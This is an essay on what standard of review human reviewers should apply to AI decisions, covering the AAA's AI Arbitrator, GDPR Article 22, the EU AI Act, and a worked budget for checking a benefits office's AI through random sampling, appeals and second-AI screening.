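Organisations and lawmakers that require people to review AI decisions specify who must review them, what powers the reviewer needs and sometimes how long the reviewer has. They mostly don't specify how convinced the reviewer must be that the AI is wrong before changing its decision. For example, a food-assistance office that keeps a caseworker in charge of its AI still has to tell her how wrong a denial must be before she changes it.

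### An AI that drafts arbitration awards

In arbitration, both sides of a dispute agree to accept the decision of a private arbitrator instead of a judge. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs such proceedings, launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that depend entirely on documents. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI summarises their claims and evidence, and they correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues, a human arbitrator comments on the analyses, and the AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and signs it.

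The AI is the first decision-maker under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). The parties consent to have it "make a preliminary decision in the case", and the human arbitrator "can approve, edit, or rewrite any part of the draft award". The rules don't specify when she should use each of these powers. If the AI's reading of a contract is defensible but she finds another slightly more convincing, she could approve the draft or rewrite it and comply with the rules either way.

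The launch version of the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) described the human arbitrator's job as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's decision. The AAA added "revising as needed" in February 2026, but did not define what makes a revision necessary. Its explanations for users suggest two different standards. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the arbitrator responsible for "detecting and correcting any deficiencies", which sounds like a search for mistakes. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) has her make whatever changes she considers appropriate, which is closer to de novo review.

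There is a good case for de novo review here. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out, the restriction to documents excludes any case that depends on a witness's credibility, so the human arbitrator can read everything the AI read. Her review is also the only time a person considers the merits, whereas an appeals court that defers to a trial judge is deferring to a person who has heard the whole case. After she signs, the parties can ask her to correct clerical or calculation errors, but she may not reopen the decision, and courts don't overturn awards for ordinary mistakes.

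Time and money, however, put pressure on arbitrators to review the AI's drafts less closely. The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for commenting on the summaries. The claimant's $2,500 fee covers both the AAA's costs and the arbitrator's pay. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, even the whole fee would pay for only about six hours of the arbitrator's time. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page reports that early cases finished 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less. *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks how arbitrators can check the AI's output and still save time. The savings might come from better-organised files, or from arbitrators thinking less about each case. Figures on how often arbitrators change the drafts, and on which points, would help distinguish between these explanations.

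The arbitrator also gets less help than an appeals judge does. The parties never see the AI's draft or its analysis of the issues, so neither side can point out the weakest step. The AI picks the arbitrator who will review it from the AAA's list, whereas trial judges don't choose the panel that hears the appeal. A party can have the arbitrator removed by objecting that she is biased. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, New York lawyer Omer Er said that the human's job shifts from "de novo decision-making" to assessing a machine's reasoning. He warned against her becoming a "passive endorser".

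In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award by an arbitrator who had not checked his legal authorities. He had dismissed a care provider's claim for back pay from a public health institution because the notice of disagreement came too late. The authorities he added to those the parties cited either did not exist or concerned something else, apparently because an AI had invented them. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

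Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the court annulled the award because the parties had chosen the arbitrator to decide, and he had probably given up part of that job. The court refused to consider whether he was right about the deadline, because an application to annul an award is not an appeal. It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it left open whether every false citation would justify an annulment.

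The arbitrator's authority came from the parties, and they could have given some of it to an AI. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, advises arbitrators not to delegate legal analysis to AI if that could influence the decision. The AAA's system does delegate it, but with the parties' consent. The parties could also agree on a standard of review. They might have the arbitrator interpret the contract independently but accept the AI's invoice totals unless they are clearly wrong. The published rules don't offer that choice, which will matter more if the system spreads. The AAA planned to extend it to other kinds of dispute later in 2026, as Lerner reports in *Arbitration* (2026).

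### Review duties in Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right at least to obtain "human intervention", express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions, which a benefits office would probably need, must contain its own suitable safeguards.

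An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells banks a score predicting whether someone will repay a loan. The bank then grants or refuses the loan. The court explained in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that the score is itself an automated decision if banks give it "a determining role". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, the court relied on a finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", even though the bank had the formal power to ignore the score.

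But a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence. If an AI and a careful caseworker are each right on 97 percent of yes-or-no claims and make independent errors, they will agree about 94 percent of the time even if she decides every claim herself. A caseworker who signs everything unread will agree 100 percent of the time. A court that knew only that a caseworker "almost always" followed the AI could not tell whether she had decided the claims herself or signed them unread.

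PANELFIT, a European project on data-protection ethics, cites the EU's data regulators for the view that a reviewer under Article 22 needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected adds. But if she reads everything and thinks a denial is slightly more likely wrong than right, this guidance would not help her decide whether to let it stand.

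The timing of the review can also affect a claimant's rights. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, argues that Article 22 does not apply if a person has the power to review the machine's result on the merits and uses that power. In his view, the claimant then has no separate right to human intervention, because a human has already intervened. If a court accepted a quick check as review on the merits, an office could deprive a family of a fuller review later by having someone spend six minutes on each denial before issuing it.

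The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. But a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights network EDRi.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than the GDPR does, but gives people the right to receive information, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The word "meaningful" rules out signing off decisions automatically, but it could cover both a caseworker who decides every claim afresh and one who corrects only obvious mistakes.

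The most detailed of these duties are in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the article sets no standard for how sure each must be.

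The Act lists systems that assess whether someone qualifies for public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 was due to apply to them from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. Member states endorsed the delay in May, after negotiations described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses like this one and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

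An organisation may have a legal reason to avoid writing down a deferential standard. If a bank told its staff to overrule the score only when firmly convinced it was wrong, a claimant could use the instruction as evidence that the score plays "a determining role". But leaving the standard unwritten doesn't make reviewers less deferential. Each caseworker sets her own threshold, which neither her manager nor a court can see. Assigning a standard to each question would probably be easier to defend than one instruction to defer, because a person would then decide some of the questions without any deference.

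### Standards for one benefit claim

The denial in the food-assistance example involved several decisions. The AI counted the brother as part of the household, emailed his employer, worked out his wages and refused a pay slip that arrived two days late. A workable scheme would review these decisions under different standards.

| Question | Standard of review | The caseworker changes the AI's answer if |
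|---|---|---|
| Does "household" include a brother who cooks for himself? | De novo | the office reads the rule differently |
| Was the AI allowed to email his employer? | De novo | the office reads the permission differently |
| How much did he earn last month? | Clear error | she is firmly convinced the figure is wrong |
| Should the late pay slip count? | Abuse of discretion | the choice is outside the permitted range or rests on a mistake |

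Suppose the AI added up the brother's wages correctly, but the office decides that siblings who cook separately are separate households. The wage figure stands, but the denial is wrong because his wages should not have counted. A caseworker who asked only whether the denial looked reasonable might have approved it after confirming the arithmetic.

Fresh review of the rules is difficult because an AI's output rarely shows that it has interpreted one. It just adds the brother's wages, and the caseworker can't reconsider a reading she doesn't know about. Fresh review could also make decisions less consistent, since an AI may apply rules more consistently than people do, as Posner and Saran found with the models they tested. The office can address both problems by listing the terms that affect many claims, asking the AI how it applies each one, and testing its answers on sample files. The AI's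 reading deserves something like *Skidmore* weight at that stage. Once the office has settled what a term means, the AI can apply that meaning to thousands of families as consistently as it is able.

An AI that misunderstands the limits of its authority will refer too few questions about them to caseworkers for fresh review. The office should therefore look for these questions in the log of what the AI did. For instance, a program could pick out every email to an employer, including those the AI did not refer. Caseworkers would have to spend time on these emails even when they were harmless, so a permission that keeps causing disputes is a good candidate for a fixed rule that software can enforce.

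One objection to clear-error review of facts is that the caseworker can read the same pay slips as the AI, so she shouldn't need a firm conviction to correct a number. The standard hardly matters for a simple sum, because a few minutes with the pay slips will leave her almost certain whether the AI's figure is right. It matters for findings such as whether the siblings buy food together, which the AI may have inferred from an ambiguous letter. Even then, "firmly convinced" may be more demanding than the threshold the accuracy formula gives. The office should tell her that threshold as a rough percentage instead of relying on a phrase from a court opinion.

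The reviewer also owes the AI no deference on evidence it never had. If the claimant sends in a statement from her landlord after the denial, the reviewer can decide that point herself, because the AI's finding doesn't take the statement into account.

If an office reviews an AI's decisions for abuse of discretion, it needs a reason to give the AI discretion. Trial judges have discretion partly because their cases vary too much for a general rule, but a benefits office handles thousands of similar cases of late pay slips. It could require the AI to accept any pay slip up to five days late, which would leave less room for hidden bias. Friendly also recommended rules for considerations that recur in court. Discretion is easier to justify for circumstances the office can't anticipate in a rule, such as a claimant's stay in hospital. Where the office does allow discretion, it should compare the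 AI's refusals across groups every month.

### Dividing 600 hours

A scheme like this has to fit the time available. Suppose, with invented figures, that the office receives 10,000 claims a month and its reviewers have 600 hours. A full review takes an hour and includes a phone call to the claimant or an employer. A limited review takes six minutes, in which a caseworker compares the AI's main figures with the documents and checks the log for any documents the AI did not open. Full review of every claim would take 10,000 hours and limited review 1,000, both more than the reviewers have.

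| Type of review | Claims | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of claims chosen at random | 300 | 300 |
| Full review of questions about the AI's authority | 100 | 100 |
| Limited review | 2,000 | 200 |
| None, unless the family appeals | 7,600 | 0 |

The random reviews take half the hours and will mostly confirm that the AI was right, finding about nine mistakes if 3 percent of all decisions are wrong. The same 300 hours would cover another 3,000 limited reviews, which might well correct more mistakes. But the random reviews are the office's only unbiased measure of the AI's error rate, and every threshold in the accuracy formula depends on that rate. Reviewers should decide the randomly selected claims before seeing the AI's answer.

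Suppose the office checks a random sample of 300 claims and finds no errors. If 1 percent of the AI's decisions were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The office can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of claims checked gives approximately the same limit.

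An error rate just under 1 percent would still mean nearly 100 wrong decisions a month. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice only 80 percent, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.2 percent. A sample with no errors also shows little about small groups. If workers at one large employer file 2 percent of the claims, the sample will include about six of theirs. Six correct decisions would show only that the error rate for those workers' claims is below about 39 percent.

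Denials are a smaller group too, and mistakes there do the most harm. If the AI denies 3,000 of the 10,000 claims, a random sample of 300 will contain about 90 denials. Finding no errors among them puts the share of wrong denials below about 3 percent, which could still mean nearly 100 families. Sampling 150 denials and 150 approvals instead would lower that limit to about 2 percent, but the office would then have to weight the two groups to calculate the overall error rate.

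Limited reviews should also go mainly to denials. Even if all 2,000 did, roughly 900 families would have their claims denied without anyone having looked at them. This would be unlawful where the rules require a person to review every denial, as they do in the Medicare pilot. To comply, the office could give all 3,000 denials a limited review, which would take 300 hours. After the 100 questions about authority, it would have 200 hours left for random claims. If it found no errors in a sample of 200, it could conclude only that the error rate was below about 1.5 percent. Requiring a person to review every denial would therefore leave the office with less information about how well its AI works.

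### What appeals add

Random checks measure the error rate but find few of the mistakes. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 denials are wrong. The 90 denials in the random sample will include four or five of them. If 60 of the wrongly denied families appeal, along with 100 families whose denials were right, 60 of the 160 appeals should succeed. Reviewing an appeal is more than seven times as likely to uncover a wrong denial as reviewing a denial chosen at random.

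Appeals also bring in information that is missing from the files. The claimant knows that her brother cooks for himself, even if her file doesn't mention it. She can also argue that the office has misread "household", a mistake that a random check is unlikely to reveal. If one successful appeal shows that the AI misread an employer's pay slips, the office can correct the other 199 claims from that employer's workers without waiting for each family to object.

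But the office can't judge how accurate its AI is from the number of successful appeals. In the example, 90 wrongly denied families never appealed, perhaps because they did not understand the letter or were too ill to respond. Families who were overpaid have no reason to appeal. And if a local charity starts helping people with their forms, successful appeals may double in a month while the AI's error rate stays the same. The office needs the random sample to find out whether the AI has become less accurate.

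The budget above has no time for appeals. If each appeal takes an hour, 160 appeals would use the time set aside for 1,600 of the 2,000 limited reviews. An office that expects appeals should reserve hours for them, because otherwise caseworkers will have a reason to discourage people from appealing. A caseworker who did not sign the denial should hear the appeal and decide afresh any point the family disputes. The denial letter has to give details that the family can dispute, such as "we counted your brother's wages of $1,900".

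### When a second AI may screen cases

The office still has to choose which denials get a limited review. It could run a second AI on all 10,000 claims and have a person review those where the two systems disagree. This works best for facts that the second AI can establish independently, such as the total on four pay slips. The second AI should come from a different supplier and read the original documents, not the first AI's summary.

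Because AI models share many errors, the two systems' agreement should never exempt a claim from the random sample. The sample also shows whether screening by the second AI works. If the second AI disagrees with the first on 1,500 of the 10,000 claims, about 45 of those will be among the 300 random reviews. If seven or eight of nine errors found in the sample are in those 45, the second AI is directing caseworkers to the right files. If only one or two are, it is doing no better than chance, and the office could just as well pick the 2,000 claims at random.

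A second AI should not reject appeals or decide whether the first one exceeded its authority, since the limits of that authority depend on what the office meant the first AI to do. If a family's complaint about an AI decision went only to another AI, the family would not have had the human intervention that the GDPR guarantees for automated decisions based on a contract or consent. A second AI could still help a caseworker with an appeal, for example by finding the page in a 300-page file that mentions the family's landlord.

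### Tightening and relaxing the standards

The results of these checks should change how far caseworkers defer. If the errors in the random sample mostly involve self-employed claimants, the office can require fresh review of their income and keep the existing standard for employees. Tightening the standard for everyone would take up caseworkers' time on claims where the AI does well.

A sample with no errors is a reason to defer to the AI more, but not completely. Finding no errors in 90 denials supports treating the AI's denials as about 97 percent right. If a wrong denial does five times as much harm as a wrong payment, a caseworker should then overturn a denial when the file alone makes her about 87 percent sure that it is wrong. By the same formula, an office that assumed 100 percent accuracy from this sample would never overturn a denial.

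Relaxing a standard takes longer to justify than tightening one. To show that fewer than 1 percent of denials are wrong, the office would need about 300 denials without an error, which takes more than three months at 90 a month. If the supplier updates the AI in the third month, the count should start again unless tests show that the two versions behave alike. By contrast, one misread pay slip can be enough to suspect a pattern, and the office can confirm it in an afternoon by checking other slips from the same employer. It can then stop deferring to the AI on those slips at once, and resume after the supplier has fixed the problem.

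The office could test its caseworkers by mixing 40 deliberately wrong denials into the limited reviews, making sure that none reaches a family. If caseworkers catch only ten, telling them to defer less would not help much, because they can't doubt a mistake they haven't noticed. They need more time per claim, which means each of them reviews fewer claims. A senior colleague could also re-examine a sample of the denials that caseworkers overturned. If most of those denials were right, caseworkers are overruling the AI too readily. If nearly all were wrong, caseworkers may be waiting for more certainty than the office wants before overturning a denial.

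The office should decide in advance which results will change a standard, and by how much. Otherwise, its managers will be tempted to relax the standard when the backlog grows, whatever the sample shows.
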